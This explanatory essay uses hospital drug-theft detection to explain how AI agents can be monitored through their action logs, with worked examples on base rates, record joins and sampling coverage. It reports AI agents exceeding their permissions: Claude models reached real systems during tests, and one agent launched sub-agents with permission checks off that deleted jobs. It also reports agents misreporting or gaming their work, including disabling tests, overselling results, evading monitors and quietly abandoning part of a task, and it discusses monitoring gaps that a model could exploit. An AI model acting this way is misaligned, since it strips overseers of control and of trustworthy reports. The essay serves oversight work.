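# What hospital drug-theft detection teaches about monitoring AI agents through their action logs

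## How hospitals look for drug theft by staff, and what AI agents leave in their logs

Drug diversion is the transfer of a controlled drug from lawful to unlawful use. Controlled drugs are medicines that the law restricts because people misuse them, such as opioid painkillers and benzodiazepine sedatives. Diversion can involve a forged prescription, but inside a hospital it mostly means theft by staff. *Unveiling hidden connections*, a 2025 paper on emergency departments, includes such theft in its definition of diversion. Hospitals look for it mainly by searching records. Each time a nurse takes a dose from a ward's drug store, a computer records who took what, and a group of hospitals accumulates millions of these entries within a year or two.

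AI developers have begun a similar search. An AI agent is a program in which a language model operates software to pursue a goal, often at length and without a person approving each step. It leaves a log of its actions. A small share of these logs show an agent doing something nobody authorised or giving a false account of its work. Hospitals started earlier and can test their methods against confirmed cases of theft, so developers can compare their own monitoring with what hospitals do.

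### Who steals, and what theft does to patients

Nurses, anaesthetists, pharmacists and pharmacy technicians handle controlled drugs at work. Opioid addiction drives much of the theft, according to the *Clinician Brief* from the CDC, the US public-health agency. It describes three ways the theft harms patients: they go without pain relief, receive poor care from an impaired worker, or catch an infection from an injectable drug that someone has tampered with.

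Infections are the best documented of these harms. The CDC lists 13 US outbreaks between 1985 and 2018, with a total of 222 infections. In each of the two largest, in 1992 and 2012, 45 people contracted hepatitis C. The 2012 outbreak involved one radiology technician and hospitals in three states. Seven of the 13 outbreaks involved nurses, including one nurse anaesthetist. The others involved various technicians and a respiratory therapist, so the opportunity to steal seems to extend well beyond the staff who usually give the drugs. The list includes only thefts that made patients recognisably ill, so it doesn't show how often staff steal.

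### A dose's path through the hospital

The hospital pharmacy buys drugs from a wholesaler. Pharmacy staff receive the delivery, lock it in a central vault, and use it to restock the dispensing cabinets, which are locked, computerised drug stores on the wards. A nurse takes a dose out of the cabinet for a named patient, gives it, and charts it in the patient's electronic record. The nurse must discard and document any unused part of the dose, called waste, usually in front of a witness. An untouched dose can go back into stock.

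Theft can happen at any of these points. The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP) lists risks at each stage in its diversion guidelines (the edition before a 2022 revision). It gives special attention to places where the same person prescribes, obtains, prepares and administers a drug, as in operating rooms. That person also writes most of the records that could reveal a theft, while elsewhere other people usually write some of them.

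The basic check is reconciliation, which tests whether the amount dispensed equals the total given, wasted and returned. If the cabinet released 10 milligrams, the chart shows 6 given, the waste entry shows 2 and none was returned, 2 milligrams are missing. The check's value depends on whether the figures come from separate sources.

*Automatic dispensing cabinets and governance of controlled drugs* (Lichtner, Prgomet and colleagues, 2021) describes one cabinet in the intensive care unit of a Sydney children's hospital. Its controlled-drug drawers opened only with the fingerprints of two authorised staff. The cabinet recorded the date, the time, both staff members, the patient, the prescriber and the drug selected on screen. Nurses had to type in how much they discarded and how much stock remained. So some of the record came from the machine, and the rest was reported by the staff the hospital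 was monitoring.

The cabinet could check the nurse's word about the remaining stock with a "blind" count. It prompted the nurse to enter a count without showing the expected number, and to recount if the two didn't match. With the old paper register, a nurse counting stock could see the expected figure on the page. The ward still kept a safe and a paper register for patients' own medicines and liquids in multidose bottles, which the cabinet could not store.

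### Cabinet reports and reports from colleagues

Knight, May and colleagues (2022) interviewed pharmacy and compliance staff at ten US hospitals before testing a machine-learning detector there (*Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics*). Staff at every hospital said they found suspects in two ways, by checking the reports that the drug cabinets generate and by asking clinicians to report colleagues who seemed impaired.

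The cabinets produce daily and monthly reports. The daily discrepancy report lists every case in which the stock in a drawer did not match the recorded balance. In the Sydney unit, the cabinet compiled this report for the unit's manager at ten each morning, covering the previous 24 hours. Discrepancies are easier to resolve while people still remember what happened. ASHP recommends that staff resolve them by the end of the shift if they can, and that pharmacy and ward leaders resolve the rest together within 24 to 72 hours.

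Most discrepancies can arise without theft. Lichtner and colleagues list miscounts, arithmetic errors and unrecorded spills among the causes, as well as syringes that draw up roughly 0.2 to 0.4 millilitres more than the intended dose, a loss that adds up over many doses from one bottle. Staff also found more drug in stock than the register showed. Nurses took between 30 seconds and 21 hours to clear the cabinet's discrepancies, and they usually entered "error" as the reason, so a later investigator can learn very little from the entry.

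A discrepancy report also misses doses that someone removes in a patient's name but the patient never receives, because it only compares a drawer's contents with its recorded balance. The monthly report of unusual use covers part of this gap by picking out staff whose withdrawals look abnormal. ASHP wants pharmacy and ward managers to review cabinet reports at least monthly and compare them with the medication charts. It also suggests checking how much of a drug other staff gave the same patient on later shifts, and asking some patients at random whether they received their pain medicine and whether it worked.

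Colleagues see things that drug cabinets don't record, such as a nurse who is drowsy or confused on shift, but they are reluctant to report them. ASHP tells hospitals to offer an anonymous reporting channel and to protect those who use it from retaliation. Keith Berge of the Mayo Clinic, whom HealthLeaders interviewed, urges staff to speak up because a colleague who is stealing drugs endangers patients and may die. He advises hospitals to staff the hotline with qualified people who have the authority to act at once.

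Knight and colleagues found both cabinet reports inadequate because they are slow, looking back over months, can miss a person who takes steps to hide unusual use, and often flag clinicians who have stolen nothing. Two of the six authors worked for Invistics, a company that sells detection software, so they had an interest in finding fault with the reports. Still, the criticism that the reports are slow is hard to dispute, since a monthly total is no use until the month is over.

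Many hospitals have since added diversion software and surveillance teams. *Insights from a National Survey on Controlled Substance Diversion Practices* (Bastow, Borrelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that 71.2% of 66 respondents to a May 2024 survey used diversion software, and the same share had a dedicated surveillance team. The respondents came from the mailing list of an association devoted to diversion, only 14% of the list gave usable answers, and all the authors worked for the medical-technology company Becton Dickinson. The shares are probably lower among US hospitals as a whole. The 2022 revision of the ASHP guidelines also gives more prominence to surveillance technology and analytics, according to *American Society of Health-System Pharmacists updates drug diversion guidelines* in Becker's Hospital Review.

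### What an agent's action log holds

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a block of text containing its instructions and everything relevant so far, and it writes a response. If the response contains a tool call, such as a command to run or a web page to fetch, the surrounding software carries it out, adds the result to the text, and sends the updated text back to the model for another response. This continues until the model ends the run or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. The full sequence is called a trajectory, and according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), it can range from a few calls to thousands of steps.

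The action log is the stored record of all this. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several other bodies, sort its possible contents into four groups:

- what went into the model, such as prompts and instructions
- what came out, including tool calls and any written reasoning
- what the environment returned, such as terminal output
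- metadata such as timestamps and error codes

Agent logs vary in how much of this they record. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, an auditing tool that keeps one of the fuller logs. TRACE saves the complete text assembled before every model call, each tool definition and call, and changes to the agent's memory and workspace files, so an investigator can see exactly what text the agent was given at each step. It also hides the logging component from the agent. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) separates logs that capture an individual agent's tool calls from logs that also capture messages and handovers between agents. It counts a log as containing reasoning only if the software explicitly recorded some, which prompts and responses alone do not satisfy.

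Like the cabinet record, an action log combines automatically recorded events with statements by whoever is being monitored. The software around the agent can record that a command ran and what it returned, but the agent writes the explanation of why it ran the command and the closing summary of the work.

A monitor is anything that reads these records and raises alerts, whether a simple rule, a statistical model or another AI model. It can work after the event or before an action takes effect, when the action can still be blocked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both. In July 2026 the company, which develops the Claude models, reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It then deployed a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment. When the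 classifier flags one, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Separately, Anthropic ran monitors over stored transcripts of recent internal tests to find escapes that had already happened. Before the incidents it had watched some high-risk tests live, but in general it had reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

A monitor that blocks actions has to assess each one before the next steps are visible, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. A monitor that reads stored logs can use the whole trajectory and spend longer on the analysis, but by then the action has had its effect. Hospitals use both kinds of control. The Sydney cabinet checks a second fingerprint before the drawer opens, while the monthly report arrives long afterwards.

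An alternative is to have a person approve each action, but this has not worked very well for AI agents. Anthropic reported in an engineering post that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw. Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone does not prove that users were inattentive, but the company judged the approach fallible. The colleague's tip also has a counterpart in AI monitoring. Anthropic's risk report for its model Claude Opus 4.6 lists informal monitoring by staff during ordinary use alongside automatic monitoring of Claude Code's logs.

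### Where the two searches are alike, and where they differ

A nurse who steals drugs uses a valid login on a cabinet that the job requires opening many times a week. AI agents also operate with legitimate credentials, as Schuett (2026) observes in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*. Defences against intruders are therefore of limited help in both settings, and the monitor has to find misuse among ordinary uses of the same access.

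Hospitals record a great many ordinary drug movements. The ten hospitals in the study by Knight and colleagues supplied data on 27.9 million movements and had 22 known thieves. Many innocent acts also look like theft. In the Sydney unit, staff removed 2,632 controlled doses from the cabinet in about three months. They recorded waste for 64% of them, and in about a fifth of those cases they entered the waste some time after the removal. That one ward therefore had roughly 320 late waste entries, which are one of the signs that diversion investigators look for. Innocent behavior by AI agents can look suspicious too. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found an illegitimate shortcut, though it may also just have been good at the task.

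Some of the differences between monitoring nurses and monitoring AI agents favour the AI developer. Nurses are separate people, so proof that one of them steals is almost no evidence about another, but thousands of agent sessions may run on copies of one model, and a tendency seen in one session probably exists in all of them. An agent's log may also contain its reasoning, which a drug cabinet's records do not. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* points out that intent often appears there before any action. That reasoning may not stay candid, however. Anthropic tries not to train on it, for fear of teaching models to conceal their thinking, but found that it had accidentally trained on some. Developers can also rerun a session with one detail changed, as Anthropic is doing to investigate its incidents, whereas a hospital cannot rerun a shift. *From Benchmarks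 to Behaviors* cautions, though, that the model behind a provider's name may change. Hospitals have one advantage, which is that a nurse with an addiction tends to return to the cabinet, and the repetition creates a pattern that a monthly report can detect. An agent has no such craving, so it may misbehave in only one session and leave no trend.

### Four rates for judging a monitor

How well a monitor works depends on four quantities, which are easiest to understand with counts. As an invented example, suppose a developer's agents complete 100,000 trajectories in a month, 100 of which involve real misbehaviour.

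| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of trajectories that involve misbehaviour, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. *Sensitivity*, which machine-learning papers often call recall, is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Medical papers tend to report specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. *Precision* is the share of alerts that are real cases, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%.

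So a monitor that catches nine cases in ten and wrongly flags only one innocent trajectory in a hundred still produces eleven false alarms for every real find. The cause is the base rate. Writing *b* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate,

precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If misbehaviour were ten times as common, at 1%, the same monitor would have a precision of about 48%. Overall accuracy does not show how precise a monitor is. When 0.1% of trajectories contain misbehaviour, a monitor that never raised an alert would classify 99.9% of them correctly.

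Precision is also much easier to measure than sensitivity. A hospital or developer can investigate its alerts and count how many were real, at least where the investigation reaches a clear answer. Measuring sensitivity requires knowing about the ten cases in the "no alert" column, which the monitor missed.

It also matters whether a base rate counts people, transactions or trajectories. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of innocent transactions, and each honest nurse makes 500 a month. Each would get about five false alerts a month on average, and if the errors are independent, more than 99% of honest nurses would get at least one.

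## Joining separate records so that gaps show

A nurse who takes out a dose for a patient and keeps it leaves an ordinary entry in the cabinet's log and a correct drawer count. The patient's chart looks ordinary too, since it lists only the doses that someone charted. The theft becomes visible when someone compares the two records and finds a withdrawal with no matching administration. To hide that, the nurse would have to write a false entry in the chart, which doctors and later shifts read while treating the patient.

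### Balancing one nurse's shift

For each withdrawal, an auditor calculates

remainder = dispensed − given − wasted − returned.

The amount given comes from the chart, and the other figures come from the cabinet. A positive remainder is the amount of drug that no entry accounts for, while a negative one means that the chart records more drug than the nurse withdrew.

Suppose a nurse on a day shift withdraws 10 milligrams of morphine five times, and an auditor runs the check at seven in the evening.

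| Time | Patient | Dispensed | Given | Wasted | Returned | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:10 | A | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10:45 | B | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 13:20 | A | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 15:05 | C | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 17:40 | B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | 50 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 14 |

The records leave 14 milligrams unexplained, 10 of them from the withdrawal at 17:40. By the next morning, the records account for those 10. The nurse gave patient B 4 milligrams at 17:50 but didn't chart the dose until 19:25, after handing over to the night shift, and recorded the other 6 as waste a few minutes later. Running the audit a day later avoids many false gaps like this one, but it also gives a thief more time.

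The 4 milligrams from 13:20 are still unaccounted for. The nurse properly recorded the waste from the same dose given to Patient A that morning, so it is reasonable to guess that the nurse forgot to record it this time. One nurse in the Sydney unit that Lichtner and colleagues studied described forgetting such an entry and then not knowing how to add it to the cabinet's record. But the records would look the same if the nurse had kept the 4 milligrams. More arithmetic can't distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to ask what happened.

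Balancing each withdrawal separately is safer than balancing the whole shift. If this nurse had also given and charted 4 milligrams that a colleague withdrew, the resulting remainder of −4 would cancel the missing 4 in the nurse's total.

### The records hospitals join, and what breaks the joins

The cabinet and the chart cover only the last part of a drug's route. Knight and colleagues combined them with three other systems: the wholesaler's sales records, the pharmacy's stock system and the staff time clock.

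| Records compared | What a mismatch can reveal |
|---|---|
| Wholesaler's shipments and the pharmacy's receipts | Loss in transit or at delivery |
| Stock leaving the pharmacy and stock entering the cabinet | Loss while pharmacy technicians restock the wards |
| Cabinet withdrawals and waste, and doses in the chart | Loss on the ward or in the operating room |
| Time clock, and entries in the other systems | Someone handling drugs while off duty |
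| Pain scores in the chart, and cabinet withdrawals | More drug than the patient's pain would explain |

Each comparison covers one part of the drug's route, so a gap also narrows down who had the drug when it went missing. Few hospitals may be able to make all of these comparisons. Even in this study, three of the ten hospitals contributed neither wholesaler nor time-clock data.

The systems come from different vendors, so joining their records can introduce errors. A nurse may appear under a married name in the patient record and a maiden name in the cabinet's records, unless the hospital uses a single login across systems. The same drug may have a different code in each system, so Knight and colleagues needed a master list that matched the codes. They also had to allow for the many forms drugs come in. A tablet is given all at once, while a patient-controlled pump delivers small amounts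 over hours, so the amount given is a running total.

An inner join, the most common way of joining two database tables, keeps only the rows that have a match in both. It therefore drops withdrawals that have no chart entry, which are the rows an investigator is looking for. Knight and colleagues used outer joins, which keep the unmatched withdrawals and leave the chart columns blank.

Joined records can also match and still be wrong or incomplete. Lichtner and colleagues, who observed the Sydney unit, warned of an "illusion of completeness of records". They saw that a nurse could use the cabinet under the previous user's login if that person had not logged out, in which case every system would record the same wrong name. One liquid sedative was kept in the cabinet's fridge, which opened without a second fingerprint, and nurses recorded its use on paper, where an electronic comparison would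 miss it.

Investigators at the ten hospitals had needed 4 to 20 hours to reconcile one clinician's cabinet and chart entries by hand. Users of the combined data told Knight and colleagues that the same audit took 10 to 30 minutes. These are users' estimates, in a study with ties to the software's vendor, but even a much smaller time saving would matter. When audits are done by hand, a hospital has time to check only the staff it already suspects. Once software matches the records, the hospital can check everyone, and the joined records can also supply the warning signs that a detector scores.

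### A daily audit in New York

Every day, the pharmacy team at Mount Sinai Beth Israel, a New York hospital, compared the cabinets' entries for controlled drugs, including fentanyl, midazolam and ketamine, with the patient records. When the two didn't match, the team emailed the clinician and the head of the clinician's department to ask why. Clinicians who gave no explanation within 72 hours lost access to the cabinets, and their cases went to the hospital's diversion committee. *A daily audit of EHR and dispensing machines revealed documentation mistakes*, from NADDI, an association of drug-diversion investigators, describes Kayria Ahmad's conference poster on the results.

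According to the published account, discrepancies fell from 33% of monthly controlled-drug transactions to 13% over about four months. That is hard to believe, because the team found only 45 discrepancies in 1,179 transactions (3.8%) between 19 February and 17 June. The percentages would fit if they were shares of the 45 discrepancies, with 15 in the first month and 6 in the last. If so, the number did fall, but the counts are small, and without monthly transaction totals nobody can tell how much of the fall came from clinicians handling fewer drugs.

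The reasons clinicians gave were mostly mundane. The reported shares work out to 12 cases of wrong documentation in the patient record, 11 of incorrect disposal, 10 of doses that someone forgot to chart and 10 of mistakes at the cabinet. The other two were a miscommunication between colleagues and waste returned at the wrong cabinet. The team accepted the clinicians' accounts if they were feasible, but a thief could have offered any of them. The team did find one person with repeated discrepancies.

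There was no comparison group, and everyone knew about the penalty. Ahmad thought that some staff were frightened at first and took the programme very seriously. Much of any improvement probably came from better charting rather than less theft. Better charting would still help detect theft, because with fewer innocent gaps, a larger share of the remaining gaps would deserve investigation.

An earlier study suggests how much the chart adds. Anyanwu and Egwim (2016), in *The Prevalence and Determinants of Controlled Substance Discrepancies*, found 2,468 stock-count discrepancies in 367,799 transactions (0.67%) at a Houston trauma hospital in 2013, with no comparison against the chart. Mount Sinai's rate was nearly six times as high. The two hospitals may differ in many other ways, but one would expect adding the chart to raise the rate somewhat. The Houston data do not separate miscounts from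 real losses. The number of gaps found also depends on how often people look, since discrepancies peaked on Wednesdays, when the hospital usually took inventory.

### What the witness to a disposal sees

Reconciliation assumes that the amount recorded as wasted is correct, and hospitals rely on a witness to ensure that it is. Cu, Heintz and colleagues tested how well this works in *Time and Motion Analysis of Controlled Substance Disposals* (2026). For six weeks in May and June 2025, observers followed anaesthesia teams and recovery-room nurses at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco and watched 55 disposals at a single cabinet.

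The person disposing of the drug showed the witness both the syringe's label and the volume in it in 23 of the 55 cases (41.8%), and showed the witness neither in 21 (38.2%). In 44 cases (80%), the person disposing of the drug typed in all the data. In 16 cases (29%), that person both showed the witness neither the label nor the volume and typed in all the data, so the waste entry rested entirely on the word of the person it was supposed to check. Yet none of the 55 disposals led to a discrepancy in the records.

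Staff believed the checks worked better than this. In a survey that 28 of 61 people returned, the median respondent thought colleagues read the label in 78% of disposals and the volume in 75%. Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the difference. About half the witnesses had been caring directly for a patient when a colleague called them over. The wait for a witness averaged 32 seconds but once reached nine minutes.

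The sample is very small and comes from one cabinet. The staff had agreed to take part and knew someone was watching, which probably made them more careful than usual, so the true figures may be worse. Two authors have applied for a patent on using AI and optical sensors to monitor disposals, and two hold shares in a company that builds camera-based clinical tools, so they stand to gain if hospitals lose faith in witnesses. Still, the basic counts are hard to dispute. An auditor who finds a remainder of zero should next ask who supplied each number.

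### Checking an agent against records it did not write

An auditor can compare an AI agent's explanations and closing summary with records from systems outside the agent's control. A network log lists connections, a code repository stores every change to its files, and a cloud provider's audit log shows which account created, read or deleted what. The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) recommends such checks even for everyday work, because a model may write a thorough summary of a change that did not alter the core of the program.

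Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a billing program without using the internet. The agent finishes and writes a summary, which an auditor compares with four outside records.

| Agent's summary | Outside record | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Edited two files | Repository: three files changed, one of them a test file | One file |
| Ran 120 tests, all passed | Test server: 117 passed, 3 skipped | Three tests |
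| Made no network connections | Network log: one connection to a software library, one to a file-sharing site | Two connections |
| Did not use cloud storage | Cloud log: no activity | Nothing |

The unreported file and the three skipped tests are one event, because the edit to the test file switched those tests off. There might be a good reason, such as the tests no longer applying, but the summary was still wrong. The connection to the software library has a routine explanation, like late charting in a hospital, because the program that installs packages contacts the library automatically whenever it starts. The auditor then searches the action log for a tool call that could have opened the remaining connection, to the file-sharing site, and finds none, so the investigation begins with that connection.

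Looking up each statement in the summary would have exposed the wrong test result, but it would miss anything the agent left out. The auditor therefore also has to look for a tool call or statement that matches each entry in the outside records, just as the hospital's join must keep withdrawals that have no chart entry.

These joins can fail, much as they do in hospitals, when the records don't identify who acted. If several agents and the engineer who started them share one cloud account, the cloud log cannot show which of them deleted a file. Giving each session its own credentials would solve this, as long as any agents it starts also get traceable credentials. The outside log must also be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

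Drugs are easier to audit than agent actions because any amount that leaves the cabinet has to end up somewhere. Hospitals can detect a loss from the totals even if nobody knows how the theft happened. An agent can read a confidential file without using anything up, so developers have to decide in advance which kinds of action to match. A few quantities should still balance, such as the number of requests that enter and leave a system. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* suggests that an independent service write a receipt for each request before letting it through, so that software can compare the two counts and flag any gap.

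The developer's description of the test can also be a record to compare with the logs. In the incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The log of outside connections should be empty in an environment without internet access, so a single entry is enough for an alert, and nobody has to judge what the model intended. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor network activity along with the model's reasoning and actions.

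The agent's own writing is sometimes the reliable record in the comparison. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while software scored the datasets they produced. One agent objected to part of the task, decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine old ones, and wrote this in the notebook. Other agents followed its example. Nobody was comparing the notebook with the scores, which continued to look normal, and it took three days for someone to notice that progress was slow and open the notebook.

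### How much of the activity a monitor reads

A comparison can reveal a gap only where both records exist and something reads them. The record should therefore also include coverage, the share of activity that meets these conditions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gives unusually exact coverage figures for the company's internal use of its models. Two AI monitors read stored traffic from most internal users, one reading only the model's output and the other reading both input and output.

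| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
| Steps with tool calls that take actions, from the most common agent software | Input and output | 25% |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
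| An extra sample of all traffic | Input and output | 0.02% |
| Anything the output-only monitor flags | Input and output | All |

The rates were the same in the August 2026 risk report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, but Anthropic had moved the fuller monitor to a newer model. It acknowledged that the 0.2% and 0.02% samples were not consistent and that it did not monitor some non-coding use, though it logged most of that traffic.

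Even a low sampling rate is likely to pick at least one step from a long enough session. If software samples each step independently with probability *q*, the chance that it picks at least one of *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. At a 25% rate, the chance is 94% for ten steps. At 0.2%, it is 2% for ten steps and 86% for a thousand. Since a step's input usually includes earlier events in the session, the monitor may detect a bad action by sampling a later step. An action near the end of a short session is much easier to miss.

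Anthropic knew in April that its monitoring had gaps and that a model aware of its situation could in principle predict some of them. It argued that the gaps acted much like a fixed reduction in the monitor's sensitivity, because its models did not name these weaknesses when asked to guess and seemed unlikely to exploit them. If misbehaviour is spread evenly, the argument works, and a monitor that reads 90% of the activity and catches 90% of the misbehaviour in it catches 81% overall. But if half the misbehaviour happens in the 10% it doesn't read, it catches only 45%.

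Misbehaviour can be concentrated in a monitoring gap even if no model is trying to hide there. The April monitoring did not cover most evaluations or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In August Anthropic admitted that its work on containing and monitoring agents had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic says cybersecurity evaluations are unusually likely to produce the kind of behaviour seen in the July incidents, because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles and are run thousands of times. The earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic has since extended its stored-log monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents.

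Logged activity can be searched later even if nobody monitored it, as Anthropic did with its evaluation transcripts. Without a log, there may be no way to find out what happened. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

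A missing record can also be mistaken for evidence that nothing went wrong. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors who were giving feedback on its models (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). According to ai.rud.is, the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of what they flagged, so eleven months without flags looked like an absence of misuse. A later search of the stored conversations found no evidence of concerning misuse. Comparing the number of conversations the classifiers checked each day with the number contractors held would have exposed the fault on the first day.

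## Estimating how rare the misbehaviour is

Nobody has a reliable base rate for drug theft by hospital staff. Published figures run from about 0.2% to 10% of health workers. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 15% at the low end of that range and 91% at the high end. Much of the variation comes from what the figures count. Some include people who misuse drugs, some include people who have ever stolen them, and some include only the thieves a hospital caught within a year or two.

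### Where the 10% figure comes from

Several publications give a figure of about 10%, but they use it for different measures. The Joint Commission's *Drug diversion and impaired health care workers*, a 2019 bulletin from a body that accredits US hospitals, says about 10% of health workers are "abusing drugs". It credits the number to the American Nurses Association and to SAMHSA, the US agency for substance abuse and mental health, but cites no specific report from either. Knight and colleagues say roughly 10% of US health workers abuse controlled substances, and that this matches the rate in the US population.

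The number can't be a rate of hospital theft, because it is the same for nurses as for Americans in general, most of whom have no access to a hospital's drug cabinets. Many people who misuse drugs or alcohol never steal drugs from an employer, because they drink, buy on the street or overuse their own prescriptions.

A later article, *Controlled Substance Waste* (Breve, LeQuang and Batastini, 2022), uses the figure both for health professionals who have a substance use disorder and for those who have ever stolen drugs. It cites the Joint Commission's bulletin for an estimate that 10% or more of health professionals "have diverted" controlled drugs, but that claim does not appear in the bulletin. Elsewhere the article cites a 2007 national survey for the statement that one in ten has a substance use disorder.

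Cu and colleagues give a lower range, 1% to 8%, in their letter on drug disposal. The letter is about anaesthesia and recovery-room staff, but the source it cites for the range is a 2018 study of diversion by pharmacists, interns and technicians in pharmacies. The letter also doesn't give the period that the range covers. The 28 staff who answered the letter's survey guessed a much higher rate for diversion nationally, with a median of 25%. That figure is a guess rather than a measurement of theft, and Cu and colleagues suggest that it may reflect distrust of the disposal process at their hospital.

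### Nurses whom hospitals caught

Confirmed cases give a much smaller number. Knight and colleagues tested a detector on 22 known thieves, all nurses in three health systems. Those systems had 11,541 nurses in total, so the known thieves made up 0.19% of them. A fourth system supplied records for another 7,496 nurses but no list of known thieves. Including those nurses would lower the rate to 0.12%, but that would assume the fourth system had no theft.

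The three systems also differ from one another. The last three columns are calculated from the study's counts of cases, nurses, months and beds.

| Health system | Known thieves | Nurses | Months of data | Share of nurses | Share per year | Thieves per 100 beds per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piedmont | 9 | 2,627 | 24 | 0.34% | 0.17% | 1.3 |
| Scripps | 7 | 8,097 | 8 | 0.09% | 0.13% | 0.7 |
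| System 4 | 6 | 817 | 18 | 0.73% | 0.49% | 0.4 |
| All three | 22 | 11,541 | 8 to 24 | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.7 |

The share of nurses caught is more than eight times as high in System 4 as at Scripps. This is partly because the study covered 18 months at System 4 and only 8 at Scripps, and converting to yearly rates cuts the difference to less than fourfold. The rest may come from how each system counted its nurses. System 4 listed 817 nurses for 930 beds, while Piedmont listed 2,627 for 357 beds, which is hard to explain unless System 4's list left out many nurses or Piedmont's included many who rarely worked there. System 4 has the highest rate per nurse but the lowest per bed.

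The choice of dates may also bias the rate slightly upward, because the researchers ended each system's data after its last known case, which guarantees that the period includes that case. Undetected theft probably causes a much larger error in the other direction, since the 22 are only the thieves whom hospitals caught. Knight and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of 140 facilities in which 65% of respondents believed that most diversion goes undetected. If that opinion is right, the true rate is more than twice 0.19%.

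The confirmed cases also allow a rough test of the 10% figure. If 10% of these nurses had been stealing during the study, there would have been about 1,150 thieves, and the hospitals would have caught fewer than one in 50. The figure is easier to believe as a rate over a whole career. If hospitals caught 0.19% of nurses every year, they would catch about 5% of nurses at some point in a 30-year career, provided the yearly risk stayed constant. If 10% stole at some point, hospitals would be missing only about half of the thieves. So 10% is plausible for drug misuse, possible for theft over a lifetime and very hard to believe for current theft. None of the publications that quote the figure measured theft.

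A yearly rate also differs from the share of nurses stealing on any given day. If thieves typically steal for six months before someone catches them, a yearly rate of 0.19% means slightly under 0.1% of nurses are stealing at any moment. The rate per transaction is even smaller. The three systems recorded 20.7 million drug movements, so if each of the 22 thieves had stolen 100 doses, roughly one movement in 9,400 would have been a theft. A hospital needs the rate per person to decide how many staff to investigate, and the rate per transaction to decide how many cabinet entries to review.

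### What to count when the worker is an AI agent

For agents, the rate of misbehaviour could be measured over at least four units: a single action, a whole trajectory, a deployment or a model version. A deployment is a model installed for a particular use, with its own tools and permissions. A model version is one trained edition of the model, which may run in many deployments at once.

The rate of misbehaviour per action can fall even if behaviour doesn't improve. Suppose one session in 100 contains a single forbidden action. With 20 actions per session, the rate is one in 2,000 actions. If agents move to tasks with 200 actions and one session in 100 still contains one forbidden action, the rate falls to one in 20,000. The rate per session stays the same, and is usually more useful to a developer who wants to know how many tasks will end in an incident.

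The rate per person has no good equivalent for AI agents. Copies of one model share its tendencies, so there is no small group of bad copies to find and remove. For the same reason, 3,000 sessions with one version are more like 3,000 observations of one nurse than one observation each of 3,000 nurses. They can show how often that version misbehaves on the kind of work it did in those sessions, but they are weak evidence about the next version, or about the same version with different tools.

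Sessions from the same project also resemble one another, which makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. *SWE-chat* is a public dataset of real sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The *SWE-chat* dataset card lists 5,851 sessions from 205 code repositories, an average of 28.5 per repository. A standard correction for this kind of clustering is

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

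where *n* is the number of sessions, *m* is the number per repository and *ρ* is the correlation between sessions in the same repository. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 5,851 sessions carry about as much information as 1,560 independent ones. The formula assumes repositories of equal size, so if a few of them supply most of the sessions, the loss is greater.

### How often coding agents misbehave

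A 2026 study of 8,600 real coding sessions, drawn from SWE-chat and from the researchers' own work, measured overselling, in which an agent gives the user a materially better picture of its work than the evidence supports, and monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. The researchers counted a case as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences serious. They found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

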